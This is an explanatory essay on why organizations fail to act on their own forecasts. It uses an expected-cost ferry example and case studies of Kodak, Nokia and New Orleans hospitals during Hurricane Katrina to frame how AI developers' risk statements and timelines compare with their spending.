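# Why Organizations Fail to Act on Their Own Forecasts, and What It Predicts for AI Developers

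## What counts as failing to act on a forecast?

A forecast-action gap is a mismatch between what an organization predicts and what it spends or decides, given the costs it faces. The usual business examples are Kodak, which made photographic film, and Nokia, which made mobile phones. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, lists government examples of sound warnings that changed little: the US president's intelligence briefing of August 6, 2001, the signals about Hamas before October 7, 2023, and the early weeks of COVID-19. Management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman use a related term, "predictable surprises". According to the security firm Istari's summary of their argument, an organization has to recognize a threat, prioritize it and then mobilize resources against it, and it can fail at any step.

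An organization can fail to act on a forecast even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Suppose a factory's managers expect a flood, can easily afford a wall, and build nothing. They failed to act on their forecast even if the river stays low, because the test is whether their spending fit the prediction when they made the decision. This test is useful for predictions about AI, because most of them have not yet had time to prove right or wrong.

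### What is easy to mistake for a gap

Acting on a bad forecast is different from failing to act on a forecast. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, acknowledged in its 2026 share prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing capacity it would need. If Anthropic bought the capacity it had estimated, it acted on its forecast, and the forecast was wrong. Better forecasting would fix that problem, but it would not help a company that already forecasts well and ignores the result.

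An organization that disregards a warning sign sometimes never made a forecast. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) gives three reasons why organizations disregard warning signs: epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. Roughly, people may not recognize the sign, may recognize it but explain it away, or may accept it but find that the organization's structure blocks a response. Only structural impediment is clearly a forecast-action gap, because people with a blind spot never made the prediction and people in denial never accepted it.

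Disbelief is the hardest of these to tell from a real gap between forecast and action, because in both cases the organization has an accurate memo on file but has moved no money. The distinction affects the remedy, since stronger evidence may help when leaders doubt a forecast but won't when they already accept it.

An organization can also believe a forecast and be right to do little about it. The marketing professor George Day and the consultant Roger Dennis describe a "paradox of preparedness", in which the most likely response to a credible warning is to do nothing if its timing and consequences are uncertain. They treat this as a fault that leaders should correct, and often it is. But uncertain timing also lowers the value of acting today, and protection can cost more than the harm it prevents, so inaction doesn't prove failure until someone has worked out the costs.

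### Whose forecast?

Companies don't have a single mind, so the claim that a company "saw it coming" needs a person and a document behind it.

An analyst's memo shows that somebody saw the danger, but not that anyone with authority over spending read it or agreed. Civil Service World's *Why supply-chain warnings stall before they become decisions* describes this problem in government departments, where the relevant information often exists but nobody has to act on it. The article proposes setting rules in advance for when accumulated warnings require a decision.

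A budget assumption is better evidence, because the organization uses it to decide how to spend money. If a sales plan assumes that film revenue will grow by 5% a year, that is a forecast, whatever the strategy department has written. But almost any organization looks consistent when measured only against its own budget assumptions, so the useful comparison is between those assumptions and what the same managers accepted elsewhere.

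A chief executive controls the company's money, but may shape public remarks for an audience. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei may well believe that number, but a listener can't tell whether the company uses it to make decisions.

Companies are legally liable for what they tell investors, which makes it risky to invent hazards and also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable one. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator, as companies must before selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for the space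 and AI company SpaceX. Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and judged that the company was playing the danger down. The mention is brief partly because risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, as the news site The State of AI points out, and human extinction is an awkward fit for that purpose.

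Employees also make their own forecasts. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. On this question, the company's chief executive has given a range, a researcher has given a lower bound, and the company's filing contains a warning without a number.

The relevant forecast is the one accepted by the people who controlled the spending when they made the decision. The best evidence of what they accepted is private records from the time, including minutes, planning documents and forecasts made for the organization's own decisions. Historians and courts have sometimes recovered such records for old cases. For AI developers, the evidence is mostly interviews and filings, and it remains partly unclear how far the speakers believe their own numbers.

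### Four questions, and a ferry company

To decide whether a case is a forecast-action gap, one has to ask:

1. What did the organization predict, how confidently, and by what date?
2. What would acting have cost?
3. What did it spend?
4. What else could explain that spending?

A hypothetical example shows why all four are necessary. A ferry company runs boats across a strait where the government may build a bridge within five years. If the bridge opens and the company has done nothing, it loses $100 million. It could refit its boats for sightseeing cruises now for $30 million, which (to keep the sums simple) would remove the whole loss. Or it could spend $2 million on drawings and permits, which would let it refit faster once construction starts and cut the loss to $75 million.

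The company spends the $2 million. Is that a failure?

The expected cost of each choice is the money spent now plus the probability of the bridge times the loss that would remain if it were built. If the company's planners put the chance of a bridge at 10%, the expected cost of choosing the drawings is $2 million plus 10% of $75 million, or $9.5 million.

| Choice | Expected cost if the bridge is 10% likely | Expected cost if the bridge is 70% likely |
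| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $10 million | $70 million |
| Drawings and permits | $9.5 million | $54.5 million |
| Full refit | $30 million | $30 million |

If the probability is below 8%, even the drawings are a waste of money. At 10% they are the cheapest choice by a small margin. Above about 37% the refit is cheaper, and at 70% choosing the drawings is a bad mistake because they cost $24.5 million more on average.

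The cost of acting matters just as much. If the refit cost $60 million instead of $30 million, the drawings would again be the best choice at 70%. The company would then not have failed to act on its forecast, even though a critic could make the planners' memo ("bridge 70% likely") and the $2 million invoice look like a failure. These calculations also assume that the company cares only about average cost. If a $100 million loss would bankrupt it, it could sensibly pay more for protection.

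### What can spending reveal about belief?

Suppose the memo is missing and an outsider sees only the $2 million. If the refit costs $30 million and the managers minimize expected cost, the outsider can infer that they put the bridge's risk somewhere between 8% and 37%. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they do instead of what they say. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 as a way to study consumers through their purchases, since nobody could measure satisfaction directly. The method is appealing because a decision about spending millions can be better evidence of what people believe than a statement that costs them nothing.

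Inaction is hard to interpret because behavior reflects beliefs, goals and constraints all at once. The ferry managers may think a bridge is only 10% likely. They may think it is 70% likely but expect to retire first, and so count only half of any future loss. The drawings then cost them $28.25 million in expectation, less than the $30 million refit. Or they may think it is 70% likely and care about every dollar, but be unable to find a bank that will lend them $30 million. In all three cases, they pay for the drawings and not the refit. Disaster researchers face a starker version of this problem. PreventionWeb's *Why don’t people always act on early warnings?* lists both distrust after past false alarms and a lack of means to evacuate among the reasons people don't act, and someone who only counted the people who stayed home could not tell these reasons apart.

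It is well known that ordinary choice data cannot identify a person's beliefs unless one assumes "state-independent utilities", meaning that a given payoff is worth the same to the chooser however the uncertain event turns out. The assumption fails for the ferry managers who expect to retire, because a dollar lost after the bridge opens matters less to them. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes adding a second uncertain event, a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the outcome of the first is fixed. Choices involving the proxy reveal what the person believes about it given each outcome of the original event, and from those conditional beliefs the investigator can recover beliefs about the original event. The method requires putting specially built choices in front of the decision-maker, so an investigator who has only a company's published accounts cannot use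 it on the board.

Economists who study competing firms use a different method to infer what a firm expects. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* relies on changes to one firm's costs or revenue that don't directly affect its rivals' profits. If a rival changes its prices anyway, it probably expects the first firm to behave differently. This works for prices in a market with plenty of data, but it is much less help with a bet on a single unprecedented event.

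All of this still assumes that the decision-maker is rational, and organizations can be muddled. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that behavior alone does not reveal what an agent wants if the agent may be making mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A later paper, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), expresses the result as *H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(*π*), where *R* is the agent's goals, *p* is the way it turns goals into decisions, *π* is its behavior, and *H* measures uncertainty. The goals and decision process together involve more uncertainty than the behavior can resolve. For example, a company that competently pursues short-term profit can publish the same budget as one that clumsily pursues long-term survival.

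Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast the mentalist view that beliefs and preferences are real states with the behaviorist view that they merely redescribe how people are disposed to behave. A gap between forecast and action is hard to make sense of on the behaviorist view, because the company's belief is whatever belief best fits its spending. The idea of a gap requires beliefs to exist apart from budgets and leave evidence elsewhere, such as in a memo or testimony.

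Spending can still rule out some explanations. Suppose the ferry company's managers say that a bridge is 70% likely, that they care about the whole loss, and that they can afford the $30 million refit. If they spend $2 million, then either at least one of those statements is false or they made a bad decision, but the spending alone doesn't show which.

### Why compare AI developers' words with their budgets?

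AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX-owned xAI. They spend much of their money on compute, the computing capacity they use to study, train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on running models. Developers also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years. According to Mills, Anthropic's commitments totaled about $750 billion by October 2026. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A risk estimate is a judgment, in numbers or words, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

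Outsiders compare these forecasts with budgets partly because they have little other evidence. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) study the companies' hiring pages because "AI companies guard their strategies closely". They caution that a single posting may lead to ten hires or to none.

Another reason to compare AI companies' warnings with their budgets is the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that they draw attention away from data centers and military AI while executives grow rich. If the warnings are marketing, budgets should be a better guide to what the companies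 expect. People who take the warnings literally look at the same budgets because they worry that the companies mean what they say and are building the technology anyway.

Many inferences from a company's conduct to its expectations about AI are made quickly. The essay *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* lists more than a dozen, including that OpenAI wouldn't sell advertising, and Anthropic wouldn't have open jobs for software developers, if AI far beyond human ability were close. It calls these bad heuristics and argues that companies could do such things while expecting that kind of AI soon. That seems right for advertising, which brings in money a developer could spend on compute whatever its timeline. The argument is less convincing as a general rule, because signing a multi-year purchase contract that pays off only if demand arrives by a certain date is better evidence of a company's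 expectations than selling advertising is.

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying compute more cautiously than its competitors, given his forecast for AI. Amodei had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, and he was at least 95% confident that it would arrive within ten. He stood by that timeline but said that revenue could lag the technology by years, and that a company that bought compute on the most optimistic assumptions could go bankrupt if it was wrong by a single year.

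## What did Kodak and Nokia foresee, and where did their money go?

Kodak ran into the timing problem that Amodei described. One of its engineers built a working digital camera in 1975, but digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002, and Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003. Kodak's spending doesn't fit well with the popular story that comfortable managers lived off film sales and ignored their own laboratory's invention, though some of its engineers' memories do.

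### What Kodak expected

The engineer, Steve Sasson, built his prototype from a movie-camera lens, a cassette recorder, part of a voltmeter and a new kind of light sensor. *Missed Moments* (Moon, 2019), a history thesis that draws on Kodak's archives, reports that it weighed about 8 pounds and took black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. A frame of 35 mm film held roughly a thousand times as much detail. Sasson used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, to estimate that digital photography would need 15 to 20 years to compete with film. Executives let him keep working, but he later recalled that people who would have left the company by then "don't get too excited about it".

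Kodak patented its digital camera in 1978 but did not sell it. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that managers doubted customers would want to look at photographs on a television, and objected to the low resolution and high cost. These objections were sound in the 1970s, when hardly anyone would have bought an 8-pound camera that took worse pictures than a cheap film camera.

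Kodak's managers took the threat more seriously after August 1981, when Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored still pictures on a floppy disk. At about that time Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, led a study of whether and when electronic cameras could replace film. He later wrote in *The Decision Loom* that the study examined equipment prices, image and print quality, and how well cameras, displays and printers worked together. The study concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

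Barabba published that account three decades after the study, and Vinokurova and Kapoor's history, which draws on speeches and other papers in Kodak's archive, doesn't mention it. But the speeches show other executives reasoning similarly. In 1982 the chief executive, Walter Fallon, said that a frame of film could record 40 times as much as the electronic sensors of the day. A few months earlier, a colleague had pointed out that 80% of the film cameras in use cost less than $50. Both men were addressing the photographic trade, so they had some reason to sound reassuring.

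Ten years turned out to be too short. In July 1991 CNN Money (1991) reported that Sony's Mavica, first priced at $1,000, listed at $799 and sold for much less in shops. Larish observed in *Electronic Imaging In Consumer Photography* that consumers had yet to adopt such cameras. He had worked in Kodak's market intelligence department and had no wish to excuse the company; he later blamed a series of its chief executives for neglecting digital. Worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed one million in 1999. *The Evolution of Electronic Photography* (2001) forecast record sales of more than 60 million film cameras that year and predicted that cameras with new silicon sensors would replace nearly all of them within a decade.

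The change then came quickly. Rick Braddock, a Kodak director, recalled that the market had shifted "dramatically faster than we had anticipated". Kodak's forecasters predicted the direction correctly and expected the change too soon. But their estimate was a single number of years, which didn't show how steep the fall would be once it began.

### Where Kodak's money went

Kodak spent more than 5% of its revenue on research and development between 1966 and 2006. Vinokurova and Kapoor don't split this spending between film and digital work, but they give figures for the company's main attempts to find another source of growth.

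| Spending | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All research and development, 1966–2006 | $28.7 billion | Leading patents in both film and digital imaging |
| Office copiers, from 1975 | $100 million to develop the first model, then losses of $30 million a year for five years | Kodak sold the sales and service business for $688 million in 1996 |
| Sterling Drug, 1988 | $5.1 billion | Kodak sold it in parts in 1994 for about $6.2 billion |
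| Electronic photography, 1980s to 1992 | Operating losses of $200–400 million a year, by one analyst's estimate | The digital business broke even in 2003 |

Kodak's largest single bet was on drugs. Growth in film had slowed from 8–10% a year to about 4% by the early 1980s, and Kodak hoped to find medicines among the 500,000 chemical compounds in its film research library. In 1988 it outbid a Swiss drug company for Sterling, which made prescription and over-the-counter drugs. The price would have covered the electronic photography losses in the table for 13 to 25 years.

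Kodak borrowed the money, which raised debt from 35% of its capital to more than half. It later got back roughly what it had paid, after inflation, but until then the interest made it hard to invest in anything else. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, kept photography and sold the other businesses. He said that chemicals, drugs and photography all needed capital, but only film generated significant cash.

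Kodak's spending on digital technology did produce cameras. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, and in 1991 it launched the first digital version of the type of camera that professionals use. By 1994 it had sold 974 of these at $20,000 to $25,000 each, for a total of at most about $24 million. Consumers were more interested in the QuickTake 100, a much cheaper camera that Kodak designed and made for Apple. The QuickTake sold 80,000 units in its first year, about eight times the number of digital cameras that all companies combined had sold before.

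Other decisions look like attempts to protect film. In 1987 Kodak launched a set of machines for storing, displaying and transmitting electronic pictures, but it never sold the camera it had developed to go with them. In 1989 Sasson and a colleague built a much more modern digital camera. According to a New York Times article that Moon quotes, the marketing department wasn't interested, and Sasson learned that Kodak could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would reduce film sales. Economists call this the replacement effect. Kodak's best-known consumer product of the early 1990s was the Photo CD, a disc of high-resolution scans of pictures that customers had taken on film. Stephen Waybright, an engineer who worked mostly on Kodak's digital imaging until 1997, says that the strategy was to grow digital products only where they would not compete with film. By 1993, he says, it was fairly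 easy to project when an online photo service would become practical. He thought an obvious next step was to write software that let early users of Apple computers send pictures to a Kodak printing center, but this didn't fit the strategy.

Investors wanted Kodak to spend less outside film. Ty Govatos, the analyst who had estimated its digital losses, complained in 1992 of Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography". Another analyst, discussing the copiers, said Kodak would be in good shape if it stopped spending film's profits on businesses it was bad at. A chief executive who wanted to spend more on digital cameras in 1992 would have had to explain why hardly anybody was buying them eleven years after Sony's demonstration.

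### Was digital photography worth entering?

Waybright made his complaint in a reader's comment on *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its digital division. Shih says senior leaders knew what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. They avoided discussing it in public because they feared talk of decline would speed it up. He argues, against the popular story, that knowing this did not give Kodak a good business to move into.

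Film was extremely hard to make. Kodak coated plastic sheets 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet per minute and in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. A good engineer, however, could build a digital camera from parts anyone could buy. The key part, the sensor, came from the semiconductor industry, where Kodak's chemical expertise helped little and an electronics company like Sony was much better placed. Hundreds of companies entered the digital camera business, and prices fell.

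Film was much more profitable than digital cameras. Moon gives film's profit margin as about 80% in the early 1980s. If digital cameras earned 10% on the same measure (an illustrative figure), Kodak would have needed $8 of camera sales to replace the profit on each $1 of lost film sales. It would also have lost repeat purchases, because film camera owners kept buying film for years.

Kodak also had difficulty shrinking its film business smoothly. It had built its factories to run enormous batches, and film expires, so it couldn't make ten years' supply and store it. Shih remembers a whole year's sales of one type of film falling below a single batch. Smaller batches raised the cost of every roll, and dropping slow-selling types pushed professional photographers toward digital.

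Shih's division did well by the usual measures. Kodak led the US market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005, and reviewers praised its picture quality. But it found no lasting profit, and then smartphones made most separate cameras unnecessary. Vinokurova and Kapoor, drawing on company papers and press reports, come to a similar conclusion. They argue that inertia and fear of competing with film can't fully explain what happened to a company that spent decades looking for alternatives to film.

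Shih is defending his own record, and he says he saw only a limited slice of Kodak's history. His account is most convincing for the years after 1997. It doesn't address Sasson's and Waybright's complaints about earlier decisions. Nor does it address *Festschrift*, a history of Kodak's research laboratories, which blames a conservative management culture for the company's slow response to new opportunities. A faster Kodak might have built a strong online photo service in the 1990s. In cameras, though, it would probably have entered the same low-margin business earlier and eventually faced the same competition from smartphones.

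Kodak also made one prediction that was wrong. It expected people to print their digital pictures at home, which would let it sell ink at margins close to those of film. In 2005 it made Antonio Perez, a former executive of the printer maker Hewlett-Packard, its chief executive, and in 2007 it launched its own line of printers. Apple launched the iPhone the same year, and people increasingly looked at their photographs on phones instead of printing them. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, short of cash because it had been paying for the printers while closing down its film business. Kodak had acted on this forecast, and following through more fully would have made things worse.

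### Fujifilm's different bet

Fujifilm made the same product as Kodak and could see the same technology coming. In 1984, two years after Kodak demonstrated a device for viewing film pictures on a television, Fujifilm demonstrated its own, and it later sold digital cameras. But it also applied its skills in chemistry and high-speed coating to other industries, including pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, and it survived the collapse of the film market.

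Kodak had owned businesses it could have used for a similar plan. Besides Sterling Drug, it had Eastman Chemical, which Kodak's founder had set up in 1920 to supply the film factories. By the end of 1994 Kodak had disposed of both to concentrate on photography, including digital photography. Eastman Chemical became a major producer of industrial chemicals, fibers and plastics.

The same forecast could justify opposite strategies. A company that expects digital to replace film can invest in digital cameras, or it can conclude that photography is about to become a bad business and apply its expertise in chemistry to other industries. Kodak tried both and then gave up the second. Shih accepts that competing on chemistry might have worked, but says it would have meant abandoning a great consumer brand, which business schools don't teach managers to do. The comparison is evidence against the idea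 that a film maker had no way to survive, but a single comparison can't show that Kodak, which was larger and carried $9.5 billion of debt in 1993, could have copied its rival.

### What Nokia knew about the iPhone

Nokia had far less time than Kodak. At the end of 2007 it made half of the smartphones sold worldwide. Its share fell to 34% for 2010, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

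Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before it went on sale and had "pretty good specifications for it", according to a manager quoted in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016). An internal market review identified the lack of touchscreen phones as Nokia's biggest competitive weakness. The chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded the message to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this." A colleague remembers him raising touchscreens at every meeting of the executive group. Vuori and Huy also saw confidential documents from the time, which confirm that top managers recognized the problem, gave it high priority and demanded that the managers below them address it.

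In public, however, Kallasvuo told reporters in February 2007, a month after Apple announced the iPhone, that nothing he had seen so far required Nokia to change its thinking. Anyone who relied on that remark would have concluded that Nokia had missed the threat.

The harder problem was software. Nokia's smartphones ran on Symbian, an operating system that developers inside and outside the company found difficult to work with. Top managers knew they needed something better to match Apple. Nokia was developing a replacement called MeeGo, but the managers expected it to take years. One of them told Vuori and Huy that he couldn't publicly admit Symbian's weakness because he feared it would hurt sales in the meantime.

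Vuori and Huy describe where Nokia's resources went but give no sums. Nokia ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and each product unit asked for its own changes to Symbian. Engineers added these one after another to meet launch dates and never had time to rebuild the old code. Managers moved staff from the operating system to the next phone. Nokia did have money to spend. In 2007 it agreed to pay about $8 billion for Navteq, a digital mapping company.

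Nokia's touchscreen phones came late and disappointed. The first, in 2008, sold well but was about a year and a half behind schedule. A top manager called the quality of the next one, the N97, a "total fiasco". The N8, which Nokia meant as its answer to the iPhone, reached shops in October 2010, a year after its planned date and more than three years after the iPhone.

### How fear distorted the reports

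Nokia's leaders knew what they needed and ordered it, but they didn't get it. Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014. They trace the failure to two groups that were afraid of different things.

Nokia's top managers feared Apple, Google and their own shareholders. One said that an executive who missed quarterly targets would soon lose their job. They demanded touchscreen phones quickly but didn't tell the people below them how serious the threat was. Many middle managers thought the iPhone was a poor phone because it lacked the fast 3G data connection that Nokia's best models had.

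Middle managers feared their bosses and each other. Interviewees described a chairman, the chief executive until 2006, who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Managers who said a deadline was impossible risked losing responsibilities to someone who would promise to meet it, so managers made promises they thought they couldn't keep. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better before it went to executives. A software manager described waiting for another unit to admit a delay first, so that his own could ask for six extra weeks without taking the blame.

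The executives couldn't check what they heard because none of them knew much about software. One executive said people always described phones that were one or two years late as one or two months away. This did lasting damage, since nobody starts a six-month repair of the Symbian operating system when the phone is supposedly almost finished. Nokia patched Symbian again instead, which made the next phone slower and later, and the pressure from above increased.

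Fear alone probably doesn't explain the result. Vuori and Huy point out that Apple's Steve Jobs also frightened his managers and feared the competition, but he understood the technology and worked on the iPhone's display himself, so his staff would have struggled to mislead him.

The interviews took place two to nine years after the events, when everyone knew Nokia had lost. Vuori and Huy tried to limit hindsight by asking for specific incidents instead of general impressions, comparing accounts of the same event from different levels of the company, and checking them against internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books. Some accounts were still partly reconstructed. One top manager says his hair stood on end in the fall of 2005 when he learned that the iPhone would run iOS, a name Apple did not adopt until 2010. He may well have been frightened in 2005, but his account uses a later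 name, and a reader can't tell what else in it has changed.

The explanation also suits the people who gave it, because executives can say their staff misled them and middle managers can say they were too scared to speak. Vuori and Huy sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points, but the other 294 did not reply, so we don't know whether they agreed. Some evidence dates from the time, including a 2007 newspaper article about frightened Nokia employees joining unions and private notes that two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007. That makes the fear fairly credible. But interviews with people from one company can't establish how many months of delay the fear caused, or whether honest reports would have saved the phones, given how old Symbian was. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the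 only cause.

### How a new board changed course

*Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) returns to Nokia and follows it to 2013, using 121 interviews, 76 of them from the first study. Its account of 2007 to 2010 is less favorable to top managers than the first study's. Executives who knew "analytically" that they should question the Symbian strategy avoided doing so, because the alternatives meant laying off thousands of people. One influential manager tried to ban Apple products from the company. The board heard polished presentations with few hard facts, and a member of Nokia's strategy team said the team never forced management to consider other options.

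The two accounts can both be true, but they lead to different judgments of the executives. In the 2016 account, executives wanted the right thing and acted on false reports about how close they were to having it, while in the 2022 account they didn't want to know the truth.

By 2012 Nokia had given up on Symbian and was making smartphones that ran Microsoft's Windows. These also sold below target, and the company's market value had fallen from about $48 billion at the start of 2007 to about $6 billion. Risto Siilasmaa, a board member since 2009, became chairman in 2012. He thought that executives who were afraid and had only one plan to pitch to the board would leave out anything that counted against it.

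The board under Siilasmaa changed how these discussions worked:

- It wrote rules for debate, such as assuming good intentions, and enforced them. One board member apologized to an executive in front of everyone for an aggressive comment at the previous meeting.
- Executives' presentations began to include a slide called "What keeps me up at night".
- It asked for several strategies, including the worst outcomes anyone could think of, and didn't let tired executives drop the ones they disliked. Sometimes two consulting firms analyzed the same option separately.
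- It had managers test options with real partners. They negotiated with other companies and even started building phones with some of them, which showed that several attractive ideas were bad ones.

Nokia's leaders gradually changed their minds after seeing the numbers. An investment bank's analysis persuaded executives that the smartphone business, which they had thought of as the crown jewels, had a negative value. The chief financial officer suggested buying the rest of Nokia Siemens Networks, a phone network equipment maker that Nokia half owned. The idea had little appeal at first because the board had been trying to get rid of that business for seven years. In 2013 Nokia bought the other half for $2.2 billion and agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion. By December Nokia's market value had recovered to about $25 billion.

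The new way of holding meetings may deserve some of the credit, but the chairman, the chief executive and the company's finances had all changed since 2007, and interviews can't separate their effects. Denial is also harder to keep up when a business is losing money than when it sells half the smartphones in the world. The last interviews took place in 2018, when the people who had made the decision already knew that it had turned out well. The open discussion also came after the phone business was past saving, so the case shows a board helping a company leave a market rather than defend its position in time.

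### Did either company fail to act on its forecast?

The four questions from the ferry company's case give different answers for Kodak and Nokia.

Predictions at Kodak of when digital photography would threaten film ranged from ten to twenty years. Neither Barabba's account nor Sasson's gives a probability, so the ferry company's calculation can't be repeated for Kodak. Acting fully on the forecast would have meant giving up film's profits early for a business that earned very little. Kodak still lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital photography and spent billions on a hedge outside it, which doesn't fit a forecast-action gap. A smaller gap probably existed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Kodak held back products that might compete with film even though its forecast implied that film would lose those customers anyway. Poor image quality and high prices could also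 explain part of that delay.

Nokia comes closer to failing the test. Its leaders accepted by 2006 that they needed touchscreens, and came to accept that Symbian was inferior. Their two main options were both expensive. They could wait years for their own new operating system while sales of the old one fell, or adopt Google's Android and give up the profits they hoped to earn from software. Samsung adopted Android, and its smartphone share doubled from 4% in 2009 to 8% in 2010. Nokia kept spending on new phones that ran Symbian.

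Whether Nokia's spending departed from its forecast depends on what its executives believed about their engineers. If they thought a competitive phone was two months away, their spending matched a false forecast, and Nokia needed better reporting. The later interviews make this harder to accept. Executives who knew their main product was inferior and had seen repeated deadlines missed had good reason to work out what switching to Android would cost. The strategy team, whose job was to raise such questions, says it never pressed them to do so.

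## What did hospital chains and Exxon do with forecasts of harm?

Kodak and Nokia stood to lose their own sales if they ignored their forecasts. When a hospital expects a flood to cut off its power, or an oil company expects its products to warm the planet, most of the predicted harm is to other people. These forecasts are a closer comparison for AI developers' safety spending than forecasts of lost sales, because a company that ignores them may keep making money for decades.

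### Memorial Medical Center's switches

In 2004 Eric Yancovich, who ran the building systems at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, learned from the Army Corps of Engineers that a major hurricane could surround the hospital with 12 to 15 feet of water. Memorial belonged to Tenet Healthcare, one of the largest US hospital companies. Its generators were well above that level, but some of the switches connecting them to the building were in the basement or on the ground floor. The news organization ProPublica reports that Yancovich recommended raising the switches, along with pumps that supplied air and suction to patients with breathing problems. A partial bid for the electrical work came to more than $250,000. He told his supervisor in a memo that he didn't expect approval, "due to the lack of capital", and would keep the idea on file.

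Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, when about 1,800 people were sheltering in the hospital. Memorial's hurricane plan assumed backup power would last at least three days, but it failed in less than two. The backup system did not run the air-conditioning, and employees said temperatures rose above 100°F. After the storm, the building held the bodies of 45 patients, far more than any other hospital. Some doctors later acknowledged giving patients drugs to hasten their deaths, so it is hard to say how many people the power failure killed. ProPublica reported that Tenet denied the allegations but agreed to pay patients and visitors $25 million to settle a class-action lawsuit.

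Weighing the repair's cost against the expected loss, as in the ferry company's case, suggests that the repair was a good investment even for a company that counted only its own money. If a $250,000 repair would have prevented the whole $25 million settlement, it was worth making as long as the chance of such a flood was above 1% over the life of the repair. The case is still good under less generous assumptions. If the full job cost $1 million and would have avoided only half of the settlement, the threshold rises to 8%, and a flood with a 1-in-200 chance each year has almost a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. But in 2004 nobody could have known the size of the settlement, and the Corps's warning, as ProPublica describes it, gave a depth of water without a probability.

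It is also unclear how far up the company the forecast went. Yancovich wrote to his supervisor, not to Tenet's headquarters in Dallas, and in the memo he predicted a refusal but did not report one. The hospital was short of money, but Tenet may not have been. It had revenue of $9.2 billion in 2010, and during the disaster it spent more than $1 million on aircraft, buses, ambulances and security for its six hospitals in the region. This looks like what Choo calls structural impediment, because Yancovich understood the danger but had no money to spend, and the executives who controlled the money may never have heard about the switches.

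Engineers disagree about whether raising the switches would have helped. Jerry Watts, an expert for the plaintiffs, concluded that floodwater had shorted them out, much as Yancovich had predicted. Gregory Gehrt, an expert for Tenet, blamed mechanical problems in the generators. If Gehrt is right, raising the switches might not have kept the power on, but that wouldn't make it a bad idea in 2004, when nobody knew that the generators would fail.

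### Why so few hospitals moved their equipment

A senior executive made the forecast at another New Orleans hospital. Tropical Storm Allison had flooded Houston in June 2001, and some hospitals there lost power because their generators or electrical equipment were too low. The next year, New Orleans's health director, Kevin Stephens, asked the city's hospitals whether their generators could withstand a flood and what it would cost to raise them. Cameron Barr, an executive vice president at Pendleton Memorial Methodist Hospital, wrote that his hospital was not ready for 15 feet of water, according to ProPublica. One of its two main generators was on a roof, but the other would stop working in about two feet of water. Barr's "back of the envelope" estimate for protecting the buildings and moving the equipment was $7.5 million.

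The hospital never spent the money. When Katrina hit, the hospital lost power and its life-support machines stopped. Althea LaCoste, a 73-year-old patient, died after nurses spent hours pumping air into her lungs by hand, according to her family's lawyers. They say that the higher generator shut down because floodwater had stopped a fuel pump, and that a submersible pump costing less than $10,000 would have kept it running. Like the ferry company's drawings, the pump was a cheap partial measure that could have been worth buying even if the full project wasn't. But the lawyers made their argument after the storm, when they knew which part had failed.

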